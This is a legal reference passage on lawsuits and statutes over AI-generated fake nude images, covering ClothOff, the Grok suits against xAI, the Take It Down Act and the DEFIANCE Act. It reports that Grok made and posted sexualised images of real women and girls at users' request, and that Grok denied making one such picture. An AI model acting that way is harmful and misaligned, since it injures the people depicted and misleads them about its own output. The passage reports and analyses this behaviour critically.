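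## Suing ClothOff abroad and xAI at home over fake nude images

On 16 October 2025, while her suit against the classmate was still open, Jane Doe sued the alleged operators of ClothOff in federal court in New Jersey. Her lawyers had identified ClothOff, an undressing tool, as the software behind the fake nude of her at Westfield High School. The defendants are AI/Robotics Venture Strategy 3 Ltd, a British Virgin Islands company, and Alaiksandr Babichau and Dasha Babicheva, a brother and sister in Minsk, Belarus, who according to the complaint developed and oversee the service.

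Three months later, women in the United States began suing xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, over its chatbot Grok. Users of the social network X had been asking Grok to undress women in photos, and Grok had posted the results. xAI has offices in California, so the women could easily deliver court papers to it, whereas Doe's lawyers have struggled to deliver them to ClothOff. But the women then had to argue about where they could sue and whether they could keep their names private.

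### Doe's case against ClothOff

Doe wants the court to take the ClothOff site offline and have its content deleted, New Jersey 101.5 reported. Her lawyer, Vogt, told Indicator that existing law covers the harm, including product liability, the law on defective products. The complaint also relies on state and federal law on child sexual abuse images and on New Jersey privacy law. According to the complaint, ClothOff had more than 3 million users in November 2024, and people in Spain had used it to make sexual images of 21 girls aged 11 to 17.

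According to the complaint, the operators used pseudonyms, false addresses, some of them in Argentina, and other companies' payment systems to avoid being found. Guardian journalists had linked the siblings to ClothOff. ClothOff told Fox News that making sexual images of children with its tool was "technically impossible", so somebody there probably knows about the lawsuit, but a defendant's knowledge of a suit does not replace formal service of the court papers.

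Doe also has to show that the court has jurisdiction over people who may never have been to New Jersey. Claimants generally have to prove that the defendant aimed its business at the place where they are suing, for instance by advertising there or taking payments from residents. Running a website that anyone can open is usually not enough. For claims under federal law, a judge can count a foreign defendant's dealings with the whole United States if no single state's courts would have jurisdiction. This helps Doe, because ClothOff's American customers presumably lived in many states.

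### Serving papers in Minsk and the British Virgin Islands

Both places fall under the Hague Service Convention, a 1965 treaty on delivering court papers between countries. Each country chooses an office, called its Central Authority, to receive requests. The claimant's lawyer completes a standard form, attaches the papers (with a translation if the receiving country requires one) and sends everything to that office. The office delivers the papers under local law and returns a certificate, which the lawyer files with the American court. The process can take months, and it fails if the defendant's address is false.

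The company should be easier to serve than the siblings. Companies in the British Virgin Islands must keep a registered agent there, so a process server has someone to deliver the papers to. But the agent may be a firm that represents hundreds of companies and knows little about what any of them does.

US federal rules also let a judge approve another method of service abroad, such as email, unless an international agreement prohibits it. The Convention does not apply when nobody knows the defendant's address. A claimant who has searched hard and found only fake addresses may therefore have a better case for using email than one who has found the real address.

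A trademark ruling in December 2025 narrowed the option of serving foreign defendants by email. The South Korean owner of the "Baby Shark" trademarks had sued dozens of businesses in China for selling counterfeit goods and served them by email, as Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Smart Study Co., LTD v. Shenzhenshixindajixieyouxiangongsi* summarises. Most never replied, and the trial court entered default judgments against many of them. Two appeared and argued that the Convention ruled out email. The trial judge agreed and dismissed the claims against them. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, upheld the decision because China has formally objected to the Convention's alternative methods of service. The court found no exception for emergencies.

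New Jersey is in a different circuit, so *Smart Study* does not bind the judge in Doe's case. The decision's reasoning also depends on China's objection, but it still makes email a riskier way to serve a defendant. A judgment that follows invalid service is void, so a defendant can stay silent, wait for the claimant to spend money on collecting, and then ask the court to cancel the judgment.

Serving court papers by email can also fail simply because the message goes to spam. Goldman (2026), in *Spam-Filtered Email Service Unwinds a $13M Default Judgment*, describes a trademark case over orange drain-clearing tools in which the claimant lost a $13 million default judgment for this reason.

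If a Central Authority never answers, a US judge may still enter a default judgment without a certificate. The claimant must have sent the papers by a Convention route at least six months earlier and made every reasonable effort to get the certificate. If Doe's lawyers sent their request in November 2025, the earliest date for a default judgment would have been May 2026.

It is not clear that the case has got that far. In January 2026 her lawyers were still trying to serve the defendants, TechCrunch reported. New Jersey 101.5 and Louk, both writing in 2026, describe the suit without mentioning completed service, a response from the defendants, a default or a judgment.

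### What a default judgment would be worth

If Doe completes service and nobody answers, she would have a good chance of a default judgment, perhaps with statutory damages. Under the test from the start of this reference, an illustrative 90% chance of winning $150,000, with 1% of it collectable, gives an expected recovery of $1,350. Doe can pursue the case anyway because a Yale Law School clinic represents her for free and she mainly wants the site gone, but few of the people whose pictures are put through such a tool will find a clinic.

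The 1% is a guess, but larger claimants have also struggled to make foreign internet companies change. In November 2025 the American broadcaster DISH won a default judgment of $41.85 million against Virtual Systems, a Ukrainian hosting company, and its owner. DISH had accused the company of ignoring more than 500 notices about pirate television services. A year later the company asked the court in Seattle to throw out the judgment, and the judge refused (Van der Sar, *Judge Won't Let 'DMCA-Ignored' Host Use Cox Ruling to Escape $42m Judgment*). The company's website was still welcoming such services and telling customers that Ukraine is more tolerant of copyright breaches. The judgment mattered enough for the company to fight it, but it had not put the company out of business.

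To reach assets abroad, a claimant has to ask a foreign court to recognise the American judgment. Solicitors Journal's *High Court sets aside default judgement over unenforceable Ohio ruling* reports that a US company won a default judgment in Ohio against a woman named Ying Kang, and in November 2023 used it to obtain an English judgment worth more than £2 million. In 2026 the High Court set the English judgment aside because Kang had never submitted to the Ohio court's jurisdiction, which meant the Ohio judgment had no effect in England.

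The same thing could happen to Doe. Courts in the British Virgin Islands follow English common law closely, and a company that ignored the New Jersey suit could argue that it never submitted to the court there. If that argument succeeded, Doe would have to sue again on the islands, against a company that may own nothing there. No treaty obliges a court in Minsk to enforce an American judgment either.

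She might do better with an order for ClothOff to stop, because undressing tools rely on some American businesses. Louk cites an analysis of 85 undressing sites, of which 62 used Amazon or Cloudflare for hosting or content delivery and 54 used Google's sign-in system. An order against ClothOff also binds anyone who knows of it and actively helps ClothOff break it. Whether a hosting company counts as actively helping is debatable, but many would rather drop one customer than go to court over it. The operators could then move to a host in another country.

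A default would also leave Doe without discovery from the defendants, because defendants who never appear hand over no documents. The complaint alleges that several other undressing tools run on ClothOff's software, and Indicator noted that discovery might confirm this. Doe's lawyers could still demand records from American companies that dealt with ClothOff, such as payment processors, and those records might show where the money went.

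### San Francisco's suit against the same industry

San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, had already sued the operators of 16 undressing sites in August 2024. The sites had received more than 200 million visits in the first half of that year, including about 27 million to ClothOff. Chiu sued on behalf of the people of California under the state's unfair competition law. He did not need a victim to come forward, and he did not have to prove which site had made which picture.

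The idea came from two lawyers in Chiu's office, both mothers of teenage girls, who had read an article about girls targeted with AI-made pornography. Chiu told Mantzarlis (2026), in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, that individual victims had found almost no legal recourse, partly because they could rarely tell which website had produced an image.

By February 2026, eighteen months after filing, the city had served eight defendants. Two of them, Briver LLC and Richard Tang, had settled. Chiu expected default judgments against at least three more (Itai Tech, Defirex and CodeBionic Labs) and did not describe the position of any other served defendants. His office was still trying to serve Gaofan Xu. Eleven of the original sites had shut down, "at least in California". Louk, writing a little later, reports that both settling operators agreed to close their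 sites permanently, and does not give a higher count of closures.

The phrase "at least in California" matters because an operator can block visitors from one state and carry on everywhere else, which would not help a girl in New Jersey. Someone in San Francisco could also get round the block with software that disguises their location. None of the six defendants Chiu named is the company or either of the people Doe is suing.

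Still, the city has done better than any individual claimant against these sites. Eleven of the 16 have closed, though some may have done so for other reasons or reopened under new names. But the suit does not get victims any money, because private claimants cannot collect damages under California's unfair competition law, and the penalties a city attorney wins under it go to the government.

### Louk's argument for public enforcement

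Louk thinks governments and technology platforms should do most of this work, with individual suits in a supporting role. Doe is his main example. Even a complete win against the classmate would have left ClothOff running, and the suit against ClothOff has to overcome false addresses and reach across a border. A government lawyer can sue many sites at once and outlast an operator waiting for a teenager's family to give up.

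A survey for UNICEF, the UN children's agency, supports his view. Mantzarlis reports that 1.2 million children across 11 countries said someone had targeted them with a fake nude. Courts could not hear even a small fraction of those cases one at a time.

Legislators have also turned to public enforcement. In 2025, California amended its law on fake sexual images to cover undressing sites expressly and to let the state's attorney general and city and county attorneys enforce it. The federal Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove reported images within 48 hours and leaves enforcement of that duty to a public agency. Private businesses can add pressure faster than courts can. Louk suggests that payment companies, cloud providers, app stores and the registrars that sell web addresses should enforce their own terms of service, which often already prohibit this content.

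Louk is a deputy city attorney in the office that brought the San Francisco suit, although he writes in a personal capacity. Most of the evidence for modest expectations comes from his article. Anyone can download a free image model, retrain it on pornography and open a new site, so closures may not last. After pressure from payment companies, Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models built to imitate real people. Users then uploaded more than 5,000 of them to another platform, Hugging Face. Officials, like Doe, also have trouble pursuing defendants abroad, as Xu's case shows. Louk therefore wants treaties suited to digital evidence and closer cooperation between national authorities. Both will take years.

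Another weakness in his argument, which he says less about, is that public enforcement depends on an official choosing to act. Chiu told Mantzarlis he was surprised that nobody had gone after these websites before, and his office did so because two of its lawyers happened to read an article. A victim can't make a city attorney pick her case, and if a city settles, she has no say in the terms. So there is a strong case for using public suits to close hidden operators' sites, but a weak one for relying on them to compensate victims.

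### Grok and the January class action

Louk is pessimistic about tracing these images but treats Grok as an exception, because one company makes the tool and runs the social network where the pictures appear. In December 2025, any X user could tag Grok under someone else's photo and ask for a change, and Grok would post the altered picture publicly.

Berger Montague's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), which the law firm filed against xAI in the Northern District of California on 23 January, reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days. The New York Times conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of them, or 41%, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, put the share at 65%, or about 3 million, counting sexualised images of men and children as well. On 8 January xAI limited Grok's image feature on X to paying subscribers.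 A week later it announced that Grok would stop making sexualised edits of real people in some places, but according to the complaint this changed nothing in the United States.

The lead claimant is a South Carolina woman, also called Jane Doe in the court papers. *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that she posted a fully clothed photo of herself on 2 January and found the next day that Grok had published a version showing her in a revealing bikini. She complained to X, which refused to remove the picture, and it stayed up for three days. More than a hundred people saw it, and she worried that her employer or colleagues might be among them. Grok's replies to her complaint denied that it had made the picture but apologised for what had happened to her.

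Her suit makes eleven claims, including product liability, negligence, public nuisance, privacy and defamation. It may include so many because statutes on intimate images often require nudity or a sexual act, and a bikini picture may not qualify. Her lawyers argue instead that xAI released a defective product without safeguards that competitors use, such as filters that reject certain requests and checks on finished images before anyone sees them.

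Suing in California avoided the jurisdiction problem that Doe has with ClothOff. According to the complaint, xAI's principal address is in Palo Alto and the employees mainly responsible for Grok work in the state. Section 230, which shields platforms from liability for material that others provide, may also protect xAI less than it protects defendants in most social media cases, because Grok made these pictures itself. xAI can reply that a user asked for each one.

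A group claim suits this harm better than most harms, because thousands of women have the same complaint about the same feature over the same few weeks. But some pictures were far more explicit or reached far more people than others, which could count against certification.

### The teenagers' suit and the missing stay

Three teenagers from Tennessee, two of them minors, sued xAI in March. People had turned one teenager's school yearbook and homecoming photos into illegal sexual images and spread them online, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*. A woman from Wyoming joined the suit in August as Jane Doe 4, according to Chen (2026), in *Another woman joins lawsuit accusing Grok of generating CSAM*. She says her stepfather turned a photo of her at age 11 into thousands of sexual images and shared them. Her lawyers believe he chose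 Grok because it was less restrictive than other AI models, according to Datta (2026), in *Wyoming Woman Joins Lawsuit Against Elon Musk's xAI*.

These claims are more serious than those over the bikini pictures, and the law is clearer, since sexual images of children have no free-speech protection in the United States. But a criminal case over the same events could delay them, because a child's civil suit is paused while the criminal case is pending. Neither Chen nor Datta mentions such a stay or a request for one. If prosecutors charge somebody who made the images, xAI could ask for a stay, even though nobody had charged the company. The claimant who joined in August adds to that risk, because each new claimant may bring another suspect, whose prosecution could delay the other claims.

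### Whether X's terms send a claimant to Texas

Ashley St. Clair, a writer and political commentator, sued xAI in a New York state court on 15 January 2026 over sexually explicit images of her that Grok had made. Her lawyers, C.A. Goldberg, say the case moved to federal court almost immediately. A defendant from another state can usually require such a move. xAI also sued her in federal court in northern Texas, arguing that the terms she had accepted required her to bring any claim there and seeking damages for the alleged breach.

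Clauses like this are called forum clauses. X's terms require users to bring disputes in the federal court for the Northern District of Texas or the state courts of Tarrant County. They also apply Texas law and include a waiver of the right to join class actions. American courts generally enforce forum clauses, even in standard contracts that few people read. In *Carnival Cruise Lines v. Shute* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld one printed on a cruise ticket. In *Atlantic Marine* (2013), it held that a valid clause should control in all but the most exceptional cases.

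Moving a trial can change which state's law applies, as well as add travel costs. Under *Atlantic Marine*, when a judge transfers a case because of a forum clause, the new court does not have to apply the first court's rules on which state's law governs. Someone who sued in New York to rely on a New York statute could end up in Fort Worth arguing under Texas law, probably with a second set of lawyers. The clause also lets the company file its own suit, which would make the victim a defendant in another court.

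St. Clair could argue that a contract for using a social network does not cover a sexual picture of her that a stranger requested, since she would have the same complaint if she had never opened an account. Courts look closely at a clause's wording on this point, and X's clause is broad. She could also argue that sending victims to the company's preferred court is so unfair that the clause is unenforceable, but that argument rarely succeeds.

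The South Carolina claimant's lawyers sued xAI and not the X company, perhaps partly to avoid X's terms. The forum clause should not bind someone who has never used X or Grok, which would protect many schoolchildren but not all. A minor can normally cancel a contract, but in *E.K.D. v. Facebook* (2012) a federal judge in Illinois enforced a forum clause against teenagers who had kept using the site. A girl with an X account may therefore have to sue in Texas, while a girl without one, harmed by the same kind of fake picture, can sue at home.

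### Suing without giving a name

American complaints normally have to name everyone involved, but judges allow exceptions when a claimant's need for privacy outweighs the public's interest in open courts and any unfairness to the defendant. In July 2026, a federal judge in California applied this test to a group of women suing xAI over Grok images and declined to make them reveal their identities, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. The judge found their fears of harm and retaliation reasonable.

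The experience of Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, suggests that a woman who sues xAI under her own name could prompt users to make more fakes of her. InternetUA's *Британська депутатка позивається до xAI Ілона Маска через дипфейки в Grok* (2026) reports that after Asato publicly criticised Musk and Grok, users made sexualised fakes of her, including a video in which someone appears to drug her with chloroform before a sexual assault.

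Pseudonyms therefore help protect claimants from exposure, one of the burdens described earlier, with little disadvantage to the defendant, whose lawyers can usually learn the claimant's identity in confidence. But friends or colleagues may still recognise a claimant from details in the complaint, and a judge can reconsider the pseudonym before trial. Claimants also have to argue for the protection, as the women in California did, successfully, against a company with far more money.

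### When the person who typed the request is anonymous

Knowing that Grok made a picture does not reveal who asked for it. Jess Davies, a Welsh campaigner against online misogyny, was among the women Grok undressed in images around New Year's Day 2026. In *Grok digitally undressed me on X*, she writes that the requests often came from anonymous strangers. British police investigated several such cases but had failed to identify or prosecute suspects by late September, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Deepfake Victims Left Without Justice* (2026). Victims reported that X had not answered requests for information, and some suspects appeared to be overseas.

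Police practice is part of the problem. *Grok, Nudification and Addressing Online Harms to Women and Girls*, published by the London security think tank RUSI, notes that every British force has digital investigators, but that forces have not made them a core part of their response to violence against women, so they miss chances to identify offenders.

The rules on getting data from abroad may also explain some of it. Since 2022 an agreement has let British authorities demand data directly from American companies, but only for offences with a maximum sentence of at least three years. Louk gives the British maximum for sexual deepfakes of adults as two years. For data held in the United States, police would then have to make a formal request through the US government, an older and slower route, or hope the company cooperates voluntarily.

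American law requires online companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearing house, which passes the reports to police. Masnick and Bode note on the technology blog Techdirt that police have arrested a number of people for making such images with Grok, in some cases because X had reported them. No similar duty covers images of adults, so the cases of Davies and the other British women depended on X choosing to answer.

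A victim can try to identify the anonymous user herself, but she has to do so before her suit for damages can begin. English courts can order a company that has become mixed up in someone's wrongdoing to identify the wrongdoer, and American claimants can sue an unnamed "John Doe" and demand the account records. Some American courts, including New Jersey's, first require the claimant to show evidence for her claim and try to notify the user, which protects people who have merely criticised somebody online. If X produces records, they may contain only an email address and an IP address. She then has to ask the internet provider who was using that IP address on that day, and the provider may have deleted its logs or be in another country.

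X can identify some users when it has reason to. In July xAI sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children (Moon, 2026, *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*). One case doesn't show how much xAI knows about its other users. The man's name may have come from police, and an account opened with a throwaway email address would be much harder to trace. The suit also helps xAI's defence, because it presents the user as the wrongdoer and the company as another of his victims.

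### Suing the company and leaving the users out

Asato's case does not depend on finding anyone. In July 2026 she asked the High Court in London to make xAI build lasting safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok making*). She relies on misuse of private information and on data protection law. Her lawyers say that nobody has applied privacy law directly to an AI developer before. They also found that Grok's written instructions barred it from helping with crime but placed no limits on fictional adult sexual content with dark or violent themes. They argue that this makes Grok's output the developer's choice.

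A Dutch court had already granted a similar order in March 2026. Citing EU data protection law, it told X and Grok to stop producing sexualised images of people without their consent. Louk notes that the ban reaches pictures that stop short of nudity, so it would cover the South Carolina woman's bikini picture if she lived in the Netherlands. Both the Dutch order and the one Asato wants require the company to change what Grok does, so nobody has to identify a user. xAI also has enough business in Europe to have something to lose if it disobeys.

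California's attorney general opened an investigation into xAI in January 2026 and sent the company a demand to stop, but had announced no result by the time Louk's article appeared. Minnesota banned undressing technology outright. xAI asked a federal judge to block the ban, but he refused in September, finding that the balance of interests weighed "heavily in favor of the state", according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*.

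In late November Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI. They allege that the company misled consumers about Grok's safety and deliberately gave Grok weak safeguards to attract users, Harrison Dupré reports. SpaceX responded with a long, serious public statement about protecting children, whereas Musk had laughed at the pictures in January. The states could easily serve SpaceX, and they do not need to name or produce any of the women Grok undressed. Those women are not parties to either suit, so any who want damages still have to sue for themselves, in Texas if courts enforce the forum clause.

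## Removing images without a court under the Take It Down Act

The South Carolina woman who sued xAI had first asked X to remove the picture, and X refused. Since 19 May 2026, the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) has let some people in her position require removal. A person shown in a non-consensual intimate image can send a notice to the platform where it appears, without a lawyer or a judge, and the platform has 48 hours to remove it. When President Trump signed the Act on 19 May 2025, its criminal penalties for publishing such images took effect immediately, and platforms had a year to set up a removal process.

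The Act might not have helped that claimant, whose picture showed her in a bikini. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, writes in Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* that bikini pictures technically fall outside the Act's definition of an intimate image, though she expects people to send notices about them anyway.

### What a victim has to send

A notice must be in writing and include a physical or electronic signature, enough information for the platform to find the image, contact details, and a brief statement that the person depicted believes in good faith that the image is non-consensual. That person can authorise someone else to sign.

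A victim can send a notice without knowing who made the picture or which tool they used, questions that have taken up part of Jane Doe's years of litigation. A notice also avoids the police and the press, which the Bangladeshi student Riya feared. But the victim must give a company her name and contact details, and NNEDV's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Becomes Law*, a response from a US network of domestic-violence groups, warns that the law may create privacy problems for survivors.

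The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, enforces the removal rules. In its guidance for businesses, the FTC says victims don't need an account on the platform to request removal. It also tells platforms to give each request an identifying number and to let the sender know whether they removed the image and, if not, why.

### Which platforms have to respond

The Act covers websites, apps and online services that serve the public and mainly host material from their users. The law firm Orrick expects this to include social media, messaging, image and video sharing, and gaming platforms (*Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online*, 2026). A site whose regular business includes publishing non-consensual intimate images is also covered, even if its owner chooses every picture.

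Internet access providers and email are exempt from the removal rules, as are sites that mostly publish material they select themselves, such as a news site with a comment section. If a boy emails a fake nude to his friends, the rules therefore don't apply, though they would if he shared it on Snapchat.

The Act is harder to apply to undressing tools, because a tool that returns a picture only to the user who ordered it has arguably not published anything. The FTC reads the Act more broadly and has written to a dozen of these companies as apparent covered platforms, but no court seems to have tested that reading.

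### Forty-eight hours, and the copies

Within 48 hours of receiving a valid request, the platform must remove the image and "make reasonable efforts to identify and remove any known identical copies".

Platforms usually find copies by hashing. Software turns an image file into a short code, and the platform searches for other files with the same code. If a boy posts one fake from ten accounts, a single notice should be enough to remove all ten. If he then makes a second fake from the same school photo, it has a different code and the girl has to send another notice. Some hashing methods can also match cropped or compressed copies, but the Act requires platforms to remove only identical ones.

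Orrick notes that it is not yet clear what "reasonable efforts" requires. The FTC's guidance is firmer than the statute because the FTC tells platforms that they must find and remove the copies within 48 hours, but a court would start from the statute.

The duty also covers only the platform that receives the notice, so a girl whose picture is on six platforms has to find it on each one and send six notices. Hash-sharing services can reduce that work because other platforms can use the hashes to block the same file, but the Act does not require them to. The FTC encourages platforms to share hashes with StopNCII for images of adults, and with a service run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children for images of minors. That service is also called *Take It Down*, but it is older than the Act.

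Pfefferkorn points out that generative AI makes it even harder for victims to search for images of themselves, because a user can produce many different pictures faster than a victim can report them. She also doubts that platforms could do without victims' reports, since a platform often cannot tell a non-consensual image from lawful adult pornography until the person in it complains.

### What happens if a platform ignores the notice

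The victim can report the platform to the FTC, which opened a complaint site on the day enforcement began. The agency can seek civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation (FTC, 2026). If a platform ignored 100 valid requests and each counted as one violation, it could owe about $5.3 million, which the government would keep.

The law firm Reed Smith thinks these cases would be easy to prove, because one complaint showing a valid request and an image still online would be enough. That may be slightly optimistic, because the Act penalises a failure to "reasonably comply". A platform that missed one deadline by a few hours could argue that its process was reasonable overall.

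The Act gives the victim no right to sue a platform that refuses to remove her picture. The FTC tells victims that only platforms can delete images, and that its own job is to make sure they comply. Like a consumer under Colorado's AI law, she depends on an official deciding to act.

She also gets no money from the removal process. The Act provides money only through the criminal courts, which must order convicted offenders to pay restitution. The first person sentenced under the Act, James Strahler, received 15 years for crimes that included publishing real and AI-generated sexual images, as Cole (2026) reported in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. The Act's maximum sentence is two years for publishing an image of an adult and three for an image of a child, so most of his sentence was presumably for other offences. His victims may be entitled to restitution, but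 he is unlikely to pay much of it from prison.

### The first six months

The platforms and the FTC do not appear to have published the number of notices victims have sent, the share that platforms rejected, the average time to removal or the number of complaints, and the Act does not require them to. In May, Pfefferkorn asked platforms to add these figures to their regular transparency reports, and thought the end of 2026 was a fair deadline.

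Microsoft already publishes such figures for copyright. It reports that its search engine Bing received 5,949,212 removal requests between January and June 2026, covering about 255 million web addresses, and accepted the requests for 99.71% of those addresses.

The best available evidence on the Act concerns reporting forms. Indicator checked 16 apps and platforms three times between 12 and 19 May 2026 and found a way to report fake nudes on all except Apple. On five, including Apple, Indicator could find no form for people who weren't logged in, though two of the five said they would offer one from 19 May. Having a form doesn't mean that a platform acts on reports. When researchers reported deepfake nudes to X in 2024, before the law existed, X did not remove them. In *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury*, Qiwei, Kennon and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 victims about reporting images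 to platforms and found the process "hostile, opaque, and ineffective". Those interviews also predate the Act's deadline, so they describe the problem the Act was meant to fix.

Some victims may never reach the right form. Indicator cites a review by Rachel Keels, a student at Cornell Tech, who found that adverts for paid removal services can push the free forms down in search results. Paying for help can also be risky. In October the FTC (2026) announced that a court had temporarily halted Digital Forensics, a company the FTC accuses of misleading victims of sextortion (blackmail over sexual images) into believing it would identify the criminals and end the attacks.

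The FTC has so far used letters against platforms. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to 15 large companies in May, including Meta, Snapchat, TikTok and X, to remind them of the deadline. On 20 May the agency warned the operators of 12 undressing tools that they seemed to be breaking the law by offering victims no removal process (FTC, 2026). In September it published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), with instructions for victims whose images were not removed within 48 hours. It does not appear to have brought a case against any platform under the Act. Six months is a short time to investigate and sue, but platforms deciding how quickly to answer notices have not yet seen anyone penalized.

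### Sites that will not answer

A removal notice works only if a site's operators care about US law, and those of CFake and SOCFake presumably did not. The two sites published sexual fakes of famous women, including royalty, journalists and athletes, and let visitors browse by tags such as "rape" and "degradation". On 12 June 2026 the US government announced that it had seized both domains under federal warrants and redirected them to a police notice. Prosecutors described it as the first domain seizure under the Act, TechSpot reported.

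Official counts of the images differ widely. The Justice Department's main announcement mentioned thousands, while *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*, the release from its New Jersey office, mentioned hundreds of thousands.

No victim had to send a notice to either site. The tip came from Italy's postal police, the force that traced the uploader of the Meloni videos, and American investigators then shared evidence with France, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider (2026). Such a seizure can reach a site whose owner is abroad, because an American company runs the registry for every address ending in ".com". But it does not delete the images from the owner's server, and he can put them up again under an address that a foreign registry controls. It also requires prosecutors to choose the site, and two sites full of celebrities and heads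 of state were a more obvious choice than a forum with pictures of one girl from Westfield.

Research suggests that users move elsewhere when a site closes. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied deepfake posting after two events in spring 2025. The House of Representatives passed the Act on 28 April, and a week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, shut down after a service provider dropped it. The researchers collected 48 weeks of posts from the anonymous forum 4chan and two other sites that they do not name. They used the trend in other kinds of pornography on the same sites to estimate how much deepfake posting there would have been without the two events. Actual posting stayed at or above that estimate on all three sites, and rose for a prolonged period. They found no evidence that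 the sites were taking anything down.

This is weaker evidence against the removal rule than it may seem, because the data end in September 2025, eight months before platforms had to answer notices. On one of the unnamed sites, posting was already rising before April. Image tools also improved that year, which would increase deepfakes but not other pornography, so the comparison cannot separate that effect from the effect of the closure. The study does show that a new federal law and the loss of a major site did not deter these users.

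### The objection about wrongful removal

Critics warned Congress that people would abuse the process. The Act has no penalty for a false notice, and it does not require platforms to let the person who posted the image appeal. A platform may owe $53,088 for leaving up an unlawful image but is immune from liability if it removes a lawful one in good faith. Pfefferkorn told Indicator that this leads platforms to remove images without investigating.

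If the FTC enforces the law, platforms have a financial reason to remove images even when a notice is probably invalid. Suppose a moderator thinks a notice has only a 2% chance of being valid. Ignoring it risks an average penalty of 0.02 × $53,088, or about $1,060, and a single user's post is almost never worth that much to a platform. But if the FTC pursues only one ignored notice in a thousand, the average falls to about $1. More aggressive enforcement is therefore likely to mean more wrongful removals and fewer ignored victims. The balance may also vary by company. Pfefferkorn expects platforms close to the Trump administration, especially X, to face few consequences, while politically weaker ones hurry to comply.

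She worries most about trans people, sex workers who publish their own images, and political speech. Trump gave the worry about political speech some support when he told Congress, "I'm going to use that bill for myself too". *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), published on Eric Goldman's blog, adds that the removal rules may reach more material than the criminal ban. The ban, for example, exempts images of public concern and good-faith disclosures in medicine or education, but the removal section does not repeat these exceptions.

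American copyright law lets users contest removals and makes people liable for knowingly false notices. Even so, *Transparency Report Update* (2026), from Automattic, which owns WordPress.com and Tumblr, describes continued abuse of the copyright process and says that bad actors increasingly use AI to do it. The Take It Down Act has neither protection, so its removal process will probably attract at least as much abuse.

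Supporters can reasonably reply that the Act covers only intimate images, so a politician cannot properly use it against an article or an ordinary cartoon, and a platform may reject a notice that plainly concerns something else. The immunity is also narrower than critics sometimes suggest, since it applies to removals based on facts that make the unlawful publication apparent. The strongest reply is that a platform can restore a lawful picture a week after removing it by mistake, usually with little loss to the person who posted it, whereas nobody can recall the copies strangers make of an intimate picture wrongly left up for a week.

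That last argument justifies fast removal but not denying users an appeal afterwards. Congress could keep the 48-hour deadline, let users ask for restoration and penalise people who knowingly send false notices. It should not copy the copyright procedure exactly, because that procedure can reveal to the person who posted the material who complained. This would be dangerous for a woman whose former partner posted the picture. Platform staff could review the appeal without passing on her details. Until platforms publish figures, nobody can say how much wrongful removal has occurred, if any.

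### Britain's duty to act without a notice

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 puts more of the work on platforms. It requires services to assess and reduce the risk that users will meet illegal content, including intimate images shared without consent. According to Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, British law bases platforms' duties on existing crimes, while the American Act creates a new crime and a removal process that starts with a notice. The British regulator, Ofcom, can therefore act against a site with poor systems even if no victim has found her picture there. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, and courts can order internet providers to block a site.

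This suits victims who do not know where their images are, but it is also hard to enforce against foreign sites. Ofcom sent formal demands for information to 4chan and to one of the two unnamed sites in the study. In October 2025 it fined 4chan £20,000 for not answering. 4chan had already gone to an American court to argue that a British regulator has no authority over it.

### What the DEFIANCE Act would add

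Victims who also want money need a right to sue. The 2022 federal law on intimate images that Doe used against K.G. covers real pictures, but it is less clear whether it covers fakes. The DEFIANCE Act would extend it to sexually explicit deepfakes. According to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026), a page that tracks the bill, a victim could sue anyone who knowingly made or shared the image without consent, asked for it and received it, or held it intending to share it. The defendant would have to have known that the victim did not consent, or recklessly ignored whether she did. Labelling the image as fake would not be a defence.

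She could claim statutory damages of $150,000, or $250,000 if the image was connected with sexual assault, stalking or harassment. She could instead claim her actual losses plus the defendant's profits. Courts could add punitive damages and legal fees, order the defendant to delete the images and let her use a pseudonym. She would have ten years to sue from the day she discovered the image or turned 18, whichever came later.

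The bill would reduce several of the obstacles described at the start, but it wouldn't make awards easier to collect. For example, a claimant might have $20,000 in legal costs and an 80% chance of beating a former classmate who could pay 10% of any award. On average, she would collect $12,000 from damages of $150,000 and $1,600 from an award of legal fees, so she would still expect to lose $6,400. If he could pay half, she would expect to gain $48,000. The bill would help most when the person responsible is an identifiable adult with savings or a house. It would do much less for Doe against ClothOff, or for the women whose pictures anonymous X users gave to Grok.

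The DEFIANCE Act also avoids much of the dispute about wrongful removal, because liability falls on people who acted knowingly and a court decides the facts. The digital rights group Fight for the Future supports the bill for roughly that reason. The group's campaign page, *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!*, argues that the bill is specific enough to protect online speech.

The Senate passed the bill on 13 January 2026, but the House has not voted on it. It is still at the House desk, meaning it has not gone to a committee, and Speaker Mike Johnson decides whether it reaches the floor. The media personality Paris Hilton returned to the Capitol on 17 November to ask for a vote, CBS News reported in *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026). If the House does not pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the bill lapses, and its sponsors will have to take a new one through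 both chambers.

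## The Character.AI death claims, from filing to bankruptcy

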